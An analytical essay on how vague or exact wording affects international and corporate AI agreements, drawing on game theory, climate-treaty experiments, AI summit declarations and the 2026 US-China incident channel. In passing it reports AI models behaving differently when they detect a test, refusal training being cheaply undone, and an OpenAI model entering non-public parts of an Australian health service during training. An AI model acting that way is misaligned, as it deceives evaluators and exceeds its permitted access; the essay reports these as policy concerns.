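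The vague word helps here because it leaves the government free to respond to the quality of the company's testing, which the contract cannot cover. If the government's engineers couldn't judge the testing, the company would test carelessly, the government would supply half, and the vague wording would not help. The government must also want to respond in the right way. If it preferred to supply half no matter what the company did, the company would have no reason to trust the word "appropriate".

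*Strategic Incomplete Contracts* (2014) combines a model with experiments to identify when the party offering a contract might leave out terms that would cost nothing to verify. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) shows that the party setting the terms can gain from ambiguity when the agent it hires judges every action by its worst possible result. A company that offers vague terms to a nervous partner may therefore be trying to gain from that partner's caution rather than leave room for a fair response.

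### When it pays to wait for a better rule

Suppose now that the parties want the same thing but don't know which rule would achieve it. They could adopt their best guess today. If the guess has a 50% chance of being right, and is worth 10 if right and −4 if wrong, it is worth 3 on average. Or they could sign a vague text, lose 2 through the delay, and hope to replace it with the right rule later. If they succeed with probability *r* (not Fearon's discount rate) and otherwise gain nothing, the vague text is worth 10*r* − 2 on average, which is more than the guess only if *r* is above 50%.

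Ignorance alone is therefore not enough to justify vague wording. The less the parties know, the lower the value of *r* needed to justify it. If their guess had only a 30% chance of being right, *r* would need to exceed 22%, and at 70% it would need to exceed 78%. But *r* depends both on what researchers discover and on whether the parties later agree to change the text, and those who benefit from the vague version may see no hurry.

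The choice also changes if the parties can correct an exact rule. Suppose they have an even chance of repairing a wrong guess, and a repaired rule is worth 8. The guess is right half the time, wrong but repaired a quarter of the time, and wrong and never repaired a quarter of the time. Its expected value is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so *r* would have to exceed 80% for the vague text to be better. People often give too little consideration to an exact rule with a review date, because they compare vagueness with a rule that nobody can change.

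The ozone treaties are a well-known case of vague wording that worked. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, but set no limits on the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that scientists suspected of destroying it. Governments still knew too little about the problem and disagreed about what to limit. The United States and several allies wanted to restrict aerosol sprays, as they already did at home, while the European Community wanted to cap production capacity, which suited its producers. But delegates also called for talks on a CFC protocol, which they hoped to adopt in 1987. Two months after the convention, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

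The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, with a schedule that would halve the main CFCs by the end of the century. Its parties could tighten the schedule as the science improved, and in 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out. So *r* turned out to be high, partly because the governments had arranged to return to the subject and partly because alarming evidence appeared at the right moment. It also helped that fairly few companies made CFCs and that some could hope to sell the substitutes. Montreal's success has since given the name "framework convention" some prestige, though the first text did little by itself.

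Climate negotiators used a similar design with much less success. The 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without defining the danger. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set exact, binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and developing countries had no limits to meet. Governments did not quantify the danger until 2009, when they set it at 2°C of warming, and they then left each country to choose its own contribution. The parties had scientists, regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols, as they had for ozone, but they had no cheap way to do without fossil fuels and no agreement on who should pay.

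### An exact pledge about an unknown danger

If parties know the point at which a catastrophe begins, fear of reaching it can largely replace enforcement. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, in forty groups of ten. Each player could contribute ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group fell short of a threshold, every member lost about €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and announced a personal pledge, neither of which was binding.

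When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, the obvious plan was for each player to give 15. A player who gave nothing while the others did their share would save €6 but lose €15.75, which made the game a stag hunt. Eight out of ten groups reached the threshold. All ten groups reached it when the threshold was certain but the size of the loss was not.

In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked it after everyone had contributed. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. A chip cost the player €1 and was worth €2 to the whole group, but the player got back only €0.15 in lower risk and €0.05 in ordinary benefit, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. On average, players proposed a group total of 166 chips and pledged about 158 between them, but they gave only 77, and every group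 suffered the loss.

Each chip has a larger effect when the range is narrower. With the costs above, an extra chip is worth contributing only if the range is less than about 15.8 chips wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether behaviour changed at that width by comparing five conditions, each with ten groups.

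| Possible threshold | Value to a player of an extra €1 chip | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the third row, none escaped. Better science would therefore have achieved very little by narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20, but a great deal by narrowing it further, to 10. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold.

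The players in these experiments pledged exact numbers of chips, and everyone later saw exactly who had given what, yet most players in the widest range broke their pledges. The experiments therefore don't show that vague agreements fail. The players were uncertain about where the natural threshold lay, and rewording a pledge doesn't reduce that uncertainty. A treaty that named 150 chips as the limit would not have moved the real threshold there. Vague wording is a separate problem, which can arise even when the danger is fully known. AI developers often face both problems, because they don't know which level of capability is dangerous and they promise "robust" controls against it.

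Governments have tried to make up for weak incentives by reviewing one another's pledges, as under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested a simple form of review on 195 students in groups of five. Each group had 100 chips. If the group contributed 50 or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20, and this risk fell steadily to zero as contributions rose to 100. In three of the four versions, players graded each other from 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

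Review raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. It worked best when players knew they would be graded at the end. Contributions were then 19% higher than without review, and the average risk of disaster was 62% instead of 84%, though a difference of that size could still be due to chance. Players graded straight after pledging earned good marks by promising a lot, but when grading came at the end, a higher pledge lowered a player's grade for the same contributions, because the others could see who had fallen short. Review also did little about free riders. Groups that gave 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.7 members who gave almost nothing in the first round, compared with 0.1 in groups that gave at least 75, and the more willing players cut back once they saw others giving so little.

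Barrett and Dannenberg would keep the reviews but add measures that change what each country gains by staying out. Their model is again the Montreal Protocol, whose members restricted trade in CFCs and related products with countries that had not joined. A country that expected most others to join then stood to lose more from the restrictions than it would save by free riding. The penalty depended on whether a country had joined, which was easy to see, so nobody needed to know exactly how much damage the ozone layer could take.

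## How vague wording weakens monitoring and punishment

It is much harder to check whether a rival has tested an AI model properly than whether a country has joined a treaty, and few AI promises carry an agreed penalty. A rival can still respond to a broken promise by abandoning its own restraint, but that threat matters only if the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other and can tell when one of them has broken a promise.

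### A promise over many rounds

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint gives each developer 4, a mutual race gives each 2, and a developer that races alone gets 6 while its rival gets 0. Two developers might play this game repeatedly, perhaps once for each new generation of models. Each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This fraction is low if a developer is impatient or expects the contest to end soon.

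Both developers start by holding back. After each round, a public signal suggesting a breach appears with probability *q* if one developer raced and with probability *f* if both complied. Once it appears, both race in every later round.

Let *V* be the total value to a developer of the arrangement while it lasts, and *W* the total value of racing for good. A developer that complies gets 4 now and risks a breakdown with probability *f*. One that races gets 6 and risks it with probability *q*. Complying is therefore at least as good if the extra risk costs at least the 2 gained by cheating:

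δ(*q* − *f*)(*V* − *W*) ≥ 2.

The arrangement is worth 2 more than a race in the current round, and it survives into the next with probability 1 − *f*. So *V* − *W* = 2 + δ(1 − *f*)(*V* − *W*), which gives *V* − *W* = 2/(1 − δ(1 − *f*)). Putting this into the condition above gives

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q* − 2*f*).

False alarms weaken the deterrent against cheating in two ways. They make an honest developer's prospects more like a cheat's, and they make the arrangement likely to end sooner, so a cheat has less to lose.

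Suppose a developer pledges to run a named set of hacking tests every week and publish the results. If it drops the tests, it will probably be caught, so let *q* be 0.9, and let honest mishaps cause a false alarm 5% of the time (*f* = 0.05). Restraint then holds if δ is at least 0.56, little more than the 0.5 needed with perfect monitoring. Now suppose the pledge is only to keep testing "robust". A developer that halves its tests can still call the rest robust, so *q* might be 0.4. An honest developer with unusual methods may look suspicious, so *f* might be 0.2. Restraint then holds only if δ is 1, which rules out any developer that discounts the future at all.

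These probabilities are invented, but the formula shows that restraint is possible only if *q* is more than twice *f*. Exact wording doesn't guarantee this. A promise never to use a particular algorithm in private is precise, but a rival would have almost no chance of catching a breach.

### Forgiving punishments and accidental breakdowns

If the developers race for good after a single false alarm, they lose a lot of cooperation. They could instead race for *T* rounds and then return to restraint, which changes the condition to δ(1 − δ^*T*)(*q* − 2*f*) ≥ 1 − δ. The table applies this condition to four pledges, using a weight of 0.9 for the last two columns.

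| Pledge | *q* | *f* | Lowest workable weight | Shortest workable punishment | Rounds spent cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly visible | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 rounds | 100% |
| Exact | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 2 rounds | 91% |
| Partly vague | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 8 rounds | 38% |
| Vague | 0.4 | 0.2 | None | None | – |

A shorter punishment reduces the harm done by false alarms, which helps the exact pledge a good deal. It can't make the vague pledge work, because it reduces the penalty for cheating in the same proportion.

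Cooperation can break down repeatedly even when nobody cheats. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows this for a cartel whose members agree to restrict output. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' sales, and the price can fall either because a firm oversells or because demand is weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, compete hard for a fixed period, and then restrict output again. In equilibrium no firm oversells, so every price war follows a slump in demand. The firms can infer this, but they still have to start the price war, because a firm that expected no punishment would oversell. By the same reasoning, the collapse of an AI agreement would not prove that anyone had broken it.

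Developers stuck with a vague pledge can still choose which evidence to act on. Suppose they ignore everything doubtful and respond only to blatant acts, which lowers *q* from 0.4 to 0.3 but *f* from 0.2 to 0.05. Restraint becomes possible again, though it requires eight-round punishments, and false alarms are rare enough for the developers to cooperate 71% of the time. yyasuda (2010), in *green porter model and aps1986*, quotes the economist David Pearce's more general point that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly usually loses efficiency, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. But both sides have to agree on which acts are blatant, which makes part of the pledge exact.

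The analysis so far assumes that both developers see the same signal. Under vague wording, each may judge the other by its own reading. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly seeing a breach in a given round, the chance that exactly one does is 18%, and the chance that both do is 1%. In almost every false alarm, then, one developer starts to punish while the other, which knows that it complied, sees the punishment as unprovoked. An auditor who reports the same finding to both can prevent this, even if the auditor is no more accurate than either developer's own analysts.

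### Promises that leave room for denial

In the model, wording affects only what others can detect, but in practice it may also be a clue to what the speaker intends. On the British game show *Golden Balls*, two finalists could talk before each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. The jackpots averaged more than $20,000 (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, *Split or Steal*, 2012).

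In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) classified such contestants' statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were conditional. A contestant who says "I will split" and then steals has plainly lied, but one who says "I'd split with someone I trusted" can later claim to have meant it. Contestants whose statements were implicit or conditional were less likely to split. The proposed explanation is that those who plan to steal prefer words they can reinterpret afterwards because they dislike outright lying, as the leaders in Serra-Garcia and colleagues' experiment seemed to.

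The contestants chose their own words, so this is a correlation. A contestant who plans to steal might lie if forced to say "I will split." A listener can still treat a malleable promise as a warning sign, but a weaker one when it comes from a company, because its lawyers would hedge a sincere pledge too.

Charness and Dufwenberg came closer to testing the effect of wording in *Bare promises* (2010). In an earlier experiment, they let one player write freely to another, who then decided whether to trust the writer. Promises made both trust and good conduct more common. In the later experiment, the writer could send only a ready-made promise or a blank message, and the ready-made promise had a much smaller effect. That is a little discouraging for pledges that a government drafts and companies merely sign. But in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone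 and Ploner (2026) found that compulsory, costless promises substantially increased cooperation in an online game where five players moved in turn and created a surplus only if they kept cooperating along the chain. Ready-made promises may help more when everyone has to make one, but the two games differ in too many ways to be sure.

Reputation gives people a reason to keep promises, but mainly promises that others can check. Tergiman and Villeval (2019), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, had experts make announcements to investors over several rounds. Investors could later detect some lies, while other lies remained deniable. When experts could build a reputation, they told fewer detectable lies. Their behaviour suggested that they cared more about the consequences of getting caught than about lying itself.

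### The political price of backing down

Leaders also answer to their own public, and experimenters have studied this by randomly varying the wording of leaders' statements. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) ran such an experiment within a 2006 survey of Americans, with 10,400 participants. Each participant read one story in which a country massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border, the US president made a statement, the country invaded, and the United States did nothing.

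| What the president had said | Approved of the president's handling | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | 40% | 25% |
| The US would "not tolerate" the invasion | 25% | 46% |
| The US military would protect the smaller country | 16% | 61% |

The vague threat lowered the president's approval by about 15 points and the specific one by 24. Random assignment means the wording caused the difference, but the specific threat was also stronger because it mentioned the military. Some of the extra penalty may have been for promising more rather than for being more specific.

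In a second experiment, with 2,500 people in 2008, approval was 24% for a president who made a specific threat and backed down. It was 40% for a president who carried out the threat, even though he lost the war and more than 4,000 American soldiers and achieved nothing. Because backing down is so unpopular, a specific threat is more believable, but also more likely to become the commitment trap that Sagan described.

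The same pressure would push a leader who had promised restraint towards peace, but it seems to be weaker. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, gave 2,226 Americans a similar story and tested both broken threats and broken promises to stay out. When the president stayed out, approval was 51% if he had promised to do so and 29% if he had threatened force, a penalty of 22 points. When he went in, approval was 53% if he had threatened force and 41% if he had promised to stay out, a penalty of 12 points.

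Both penalties disappeared when the president had an excuse. Some participants read that the president had new information and that military experts agreed with the change of course. Among them, approval of the broken promise rose to 51%, about the same as for the president who threatened force and used it. Approval of the abandoned threat rose to 65%, well above the rating for staying out from the start.

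Levy and colleagues suggest that the threat was easier to judge because it specified what would trigger American action. People may have understood "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". A developer that promises to pause has a similar excuse for resuming, because something new, such as a competitor's release, will nearly always happen. Listing the events that would release the developer from its pledge could rule out many such excuses. The participants were younger than Americans in general, and they judged an imaginary president. A foreign government that had relied on the promise might be less willing to accept the excuse that circumstances had changed.

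### Signals that cost something

If words alone are weak evidence, a government or company can back them with costly signals. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds for AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines whether the same four could reassure rivals that the United States would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival.

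| Signal | When the sender pays | An example from CSET | Why an aggressive state might send it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | Dominance may be worth more than its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | It gains even more than a restrained state by avoiding a preventive attack |
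| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Accounting for the AI chips in data centres | As for sunk costs |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover them later by how it acts | Investments in AI models whose workings people can interpret | The amount at stake may be too small |

Advanced AI makes the problem worse. If AI made a country far richer, a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to it. Leaders and their aims also change, so an honest signal from one president is weak evidence of what the next will intend, especially once overwhelming power is within reach.

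These objections apply to a country that might outgrow everyone else's ability to respond. Two developers of similar strength still have to deal with each other, so concerns about reputation and money constrain them more. *Demonstrating Restraint* also acknowledges that less reassurance would be enough if rivals doubted that AI could bring such dominance, or that the United States would want to abuse it. Chip accounting is useful even if it can't show whether a commitment is sincere, because it gives rivals information and so raises *q*.

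Exact wording matters most for tied hands and reducible costs, because somebody has to decide whether the sender kept its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses escrow, in which a state hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its commitment. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, racing always yields 2 more than holding back. Suppose each developer deposits a sum *D* and forfeits the deposit if a signal of breach appears against it. Racing raises the chance of forfeiture from *f* to *q*, so the deposit deters racing only if (*q* − *f*)*D* is more than 2.

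With the exact pledge above, a deposit of about 2.4 is enough, and an honest developer expects to lose only 0.12 to false alarms. With the vague pledge, the deposit must exceed 10, and an honest developer expects to lose 2. That loss cancels its entire gain from mutual restraint, so it would have no reason to join.

A state could go further and make the forbidden act impossible, for instance by building AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls such measures foreclosure guarantees. Making AI systems behave reliably is difficult, and so is deciding how much a guarantee should cover. A system that never designs a weapon may still make a discovery that people turn into one, or help to build a successor without the same limits. A guarantee broad enough to prevent these outcomes would also block a lot of useful research.

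### Matching the wording to the instrument

To rely on such a guarantee, a rival would need to confirm that the AI systems it knows about have the promised limits and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Even a thorough test of a known system may soon be out of date, because someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Inspectors would have to check that the model in use was still the one they had tested. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites Harack and colleagues (2025) on why negative claims, such as "no AI system has this tendency", are especially hard to verify.

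Baker and colleagues were more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They described six largely independent verification approaches in three groups: security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

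Each method measures something particular, so it can check only a pledge written in matching terms.

| Method | What it can measure | A pledge it could check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and inspecting data centres | Computing power at known sites | "We will declare every site with more than 1,000 AI chips" | Hidden sites |
| Devices in or attached to chips | How many chips worked together, and for how long | "No training run will exceed 10^26 operations" | Better algorithms that need fewer operations |
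| Tests of a model | Its scores on those tests | "We will not release a model that passes test T" | Abilities that the test doesn't cover |
| Comparing digital fingerprints of models | Whether two copies are identical | "We will run only the version the inspectors tested" | Copies running elsewhere |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees have seen | "Staff may report any breach to the inspectors without penalty" | Work that only a few loyal people know about |

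An exact unit makes the limit on training easier to check than a promise of "robust" controls, which an inspector could not confirm even with unlimited access. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second. Together they would need about 116 days to reach the limit of 10^26 operations. An inspector who knows that they worked together for only 60 days can confirm that the site stayed within the limit without seeing any code.

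One proposal would build devices into AI hardware to enforce limits on its use, but its designers say these could take several years to develop. Governments that want an agreement sooner would have to word it in terms of what they can already measure, mainly sites, chips and electricity.

### Keeping to the letter

The best objection to exact rules is that developers can obey them without making the public any safer. A developer that may not exceed 10^26 operations can stop just below the limit, split the work between several runs, or use the computing power it saves to run a smaller model for longer on each answer. If the rule names a test, the developer can train the model on similar questions.

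American law set exact limits on nitrogen oxide emissions from cars. Volkswagen installed illegal software in its diesel cars that recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Because the limit was exact, Volkswagen knew what result to fake, but researchers who measured exhaust on the road could also show that something was wrong. If the rule had asked only for "clean" cars, Volkswagen could have argued about what the word meant. Some AI models already behave differently when they detect a test, without an engineer having to program them to do so.

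Tax authorities deal with loopholes by combining exact rules with a general rule against contrived avoidance. The repeated game suggests why this can work. Suppose a developer finds a way to race that the exact pledge doesn't cover. The signal is then no more likely to appear than if the developer had complied, so nothing deters it from racing. A catch-all clause against "evading the purpose" of the pledge might raise the chance of catching the developer to 40%, while doubling false alarms to 10%. Restraint would hold again for any weight above 0.83. The vague clause works here because it covers only what the exact rule leaves out, and so causes fewer false alarms than an entirely vague pledge. If false alarms rose to 20%, the clause would fail too.

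An inspector who learns enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to build a better model. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that verification becomes particularly difficult when developers need to keep such knowledge from rivals, and CSET describes a similar tension between transparency and both privacy and security. If leaks reduce each developer's payoff by 1 in every round of mutual restraint, the exact pledge requires a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.56. If they reduce it by 1.9 or more, the pledge fails however good the monitoring is.

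Narrow wording can limit how much monitoring reveals. A device that reports only whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations reveals one fact, whereas an inspector asked to judge whether a company's controls are robust has reason to look at everything. The catch-all clause brings back some of this exposure, because an inspector can't rule out evasion without looking more widely. Rivals who fear spying more than loopholes might therefore prefer to leave the clause out.

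## What states have promised each other about AI

None of the joint declarations on AI provides for inspectors, so governments have not yet had to choose between leaving loopholes and allowing spying. Between November 2023 and February 2026, they held four large AI summits, in England, South Korea, France and India, and issued five main texts, all voluntary. The last column of the table shows which of the five elements (actor, trigger, action, date and check) each text's most concrete clause specifies.

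| Text | Signatories | Notable absentees | Most concrete clause | What the clause settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | Meet again in 2024 | Actor, action and date, but only for a meeting |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India | Encourage cooperation between national AI safety institutes | Actor, and part of the action |
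| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work on danger thresholds, aiming for proposals before the Paris summit | Actor and date, and part of the action |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, with the EU and the African Union Commission | US, UK | Support an observatory on AI's energy use | Part of the action |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK and China | No leading AI power | Share safety tools and tests through a voluntary platform | Part of the action |

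At Bletchley Park, governments mainly agreed on a description of the danger. The United States and China both accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories also agreed on how to respond, but in terms a government could honour without changing anything it did. They resolved to identify shared risks and develop their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate" and recognising that national approaches might differ.

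The ministers in Seoul came closest to defining a trigger. They named two severe dangers: a model that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe without safeguards, and stated an "ambition" to have proposals to consider before the Paris summit. The Paris statement, nine months later, contained no thresholds. Because the ministers had stated only an ambition, nobody could accuse them of a breach. AI companies made firmer promises about thresholds in Seoul, with the same deadline.

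### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The United States and Britain gave nearly opposite reasons for not signing the Paris statement. US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry and cautioned other countries against partnering with authoritarian regimes, but he did not object to particular clauses. A British government spokesperson said that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security.

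Britain cited vagueness as its reason for not signing the Paris text, which is a problem for the idea that vague wording attracts signatures. But a year later it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which was no clearer about global governance. The Paris text was unclear, but that was probably not Britain's whole reason. Critics suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, which the British government denied.

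Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in New Delhi, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The United States then signed the summit's declaration, which was built around voluntary initiatives. These positions were compatible because the text gave no institution any authority over American companies or policy.

### What the summits changed

Governments had planned some of the best-known results before signing anything. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, six days before the Bletchley Declaration. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, announced an American counterpart on the day of the declaration, two days after President Biden's executive order on AI. The Bletchley summit gave both governments a good occasion to announce the institutes, and may have hurried them, but the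 declaration did not create either one.

The International AI Safety Report depended more on the summit. Sunak had proposed an expert panel in advance, but he needed other governments to nominate members, and those at Bletchley agreed. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired the work since. The panel published an interim report before the Seoul summit, a full report before Paris and a second full report before New Delhi. The report has continued through several changes of government, although the United States declined to back the second full edition.

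The clearest result of the Seoul summit is a network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Nine of its ten founding members had signed the Seoul Declaration, to which leaders attached a statement on cooperation in safety science. Even this cooperation may have been largely planned before the declaration, since Britain and the United States had already agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Both countries have since removed "safety" from their institutes' names, but the institutes still test models.

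Governments have also created more forums for discussing AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) lists several meetings within about six weeks in mid-2026. They include a G7 summit in Évian, France, where the heads of leading AI companies joined the national leaders, and the first session of a UN dialogue in Geneva open to all 193 member states. The UN dialogue has its own scientific panel, so governments can now draw on two international reports on AI.

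### Did more signatures mean vaguer wording?

The five summit texts become less specific about dangerous models as the number of signatories rises, but not steadily. The Seoul Declaration had the fewest signatories and contained no deadline, while the ministers' statement had more than twice as many and contained the only deadline for anything other than a meeting. The later texts are vague about dangerous models partly because France and India, as hosts, moved the emphasis away from safety, and the texts focus mostly on access, jobs, energy and development.

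Declarations on military AI allow a better comparison because their subject stayed the same. They come from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) conferences. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported a fuller "blueprint" that stressed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

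At the third conference, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of 20 principles. The United States and China declined. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee such weapons, but only where national security allows. This was the closest any of the three texts came to a check on compliance. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even though the document was not binding.

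Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the governments' position a prisoner's dilemma, because each wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict itself more than its adversaries. His account fits the A Coruña result better than a simple dislike of detail does. But the United States also had a new administration by then, which was hostile to international rules on AI and might have refused a vaguer text too. That change alone does not explain why the total fell by about 25.

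Each signatory in A Coruña would have to do about 1.7 times as much to match the total effort of the 2024 group. The actual gap would be even larger, because restraint by 35 governments matters much less if the two with the most advanced military AI have not joined them.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made a few promises directly to each other. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, connects this to the fear that leaders might let a machine decide whether or how to start a nuclear war.

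The Lima statement is unusually definite for a text on AI, because it rules out leaving one named decision to a machine. But it includes no way to verify compliance, and it covers less than the United States had already promised on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing* a president's decision as well as carrying it out. If an AI system wrongly reported a hundred incoming missiles and recommended a reply within five minutes, a president who accepted the recommendation would have kept to the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. The American promise would also have required people to help assess the warning.

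The narrower wording probably made agreement easier, because neither government had to discuss which AI tools it uses for early warning or give up a capability it was known to want. The statement may still be useful. If an official on either side later proposes automating a nuclear launch, opponents can point to their own leader's public position.

### Two accounts of one agreement

Officials had less success with regular talks. When they met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. No further official AI dialogue took place for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls that gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to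 restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced an agreement on AI, which each government's account covers in three sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, and China's also appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two accounts differ only slightly, but some of the differences could matter.

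| Point | The White House's wording | Beijing's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the new channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

A session on 30 October would have met the American date but not the Chinese one. The two governments' different names for the technology could cause a more serious misunderstanding. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's list of eight outcomes includes no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

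If "super intelligence" is only a new name for AI, the two accounts cover the same systems. But as researchers normally use the term, it would exclude most of the software that armies use today. Suppose an ordinary American targeting program malfunctions and nearly causes a clash. A US official who wanted to keep quiet could say the program was not superintelligent, while a Chinese official would think the United States had concealed an AI incident. There is no evidence that either government chose its term to allow this, and Trump was also using the new name at home.

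### An alert channel with no definition of an alert

The US and China announced the incident channel on 26 September, Beijing time, less than a week after the US proposed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports.

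Two omissions probably helped the negotiators reach agreement. They left out chips, which avoided a dispute they could not have settled in a week. This narrowed the agreement without making it vague. They also left the duty to report undefined. To define a reportable incident, each side would have had to say something about how its armed forces and companies use AI, and accept that some embarrassing failures would count. As Fearon's bargaining model predicts, governments have little reason to fight over terms they don't expect to bind them. The negotiators may also have left the duty undefined because they ran out of time before the summit or did not yet know which incidents mattered.

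EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that the public statements don't specify what qualifies as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. LaRoche used Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication.

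Two incidents from 2026 show how hard the first gap would be to fill. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a CNN report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to help combine public and secret information about the ship, and the resulting report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board before a closer review exposed the mistake. CNN's sources said the error "almost started a war", even though nobody had lost control of a model and nothing had broken into a network.

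In the other incident, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, China would surely want to hear about it, but an American official could see it as a minor security problem for the company. The US government might also not know about it yet.

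### How the channel could fail in a crisis

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes emergencies that worry experts from both countries. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders could have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked.

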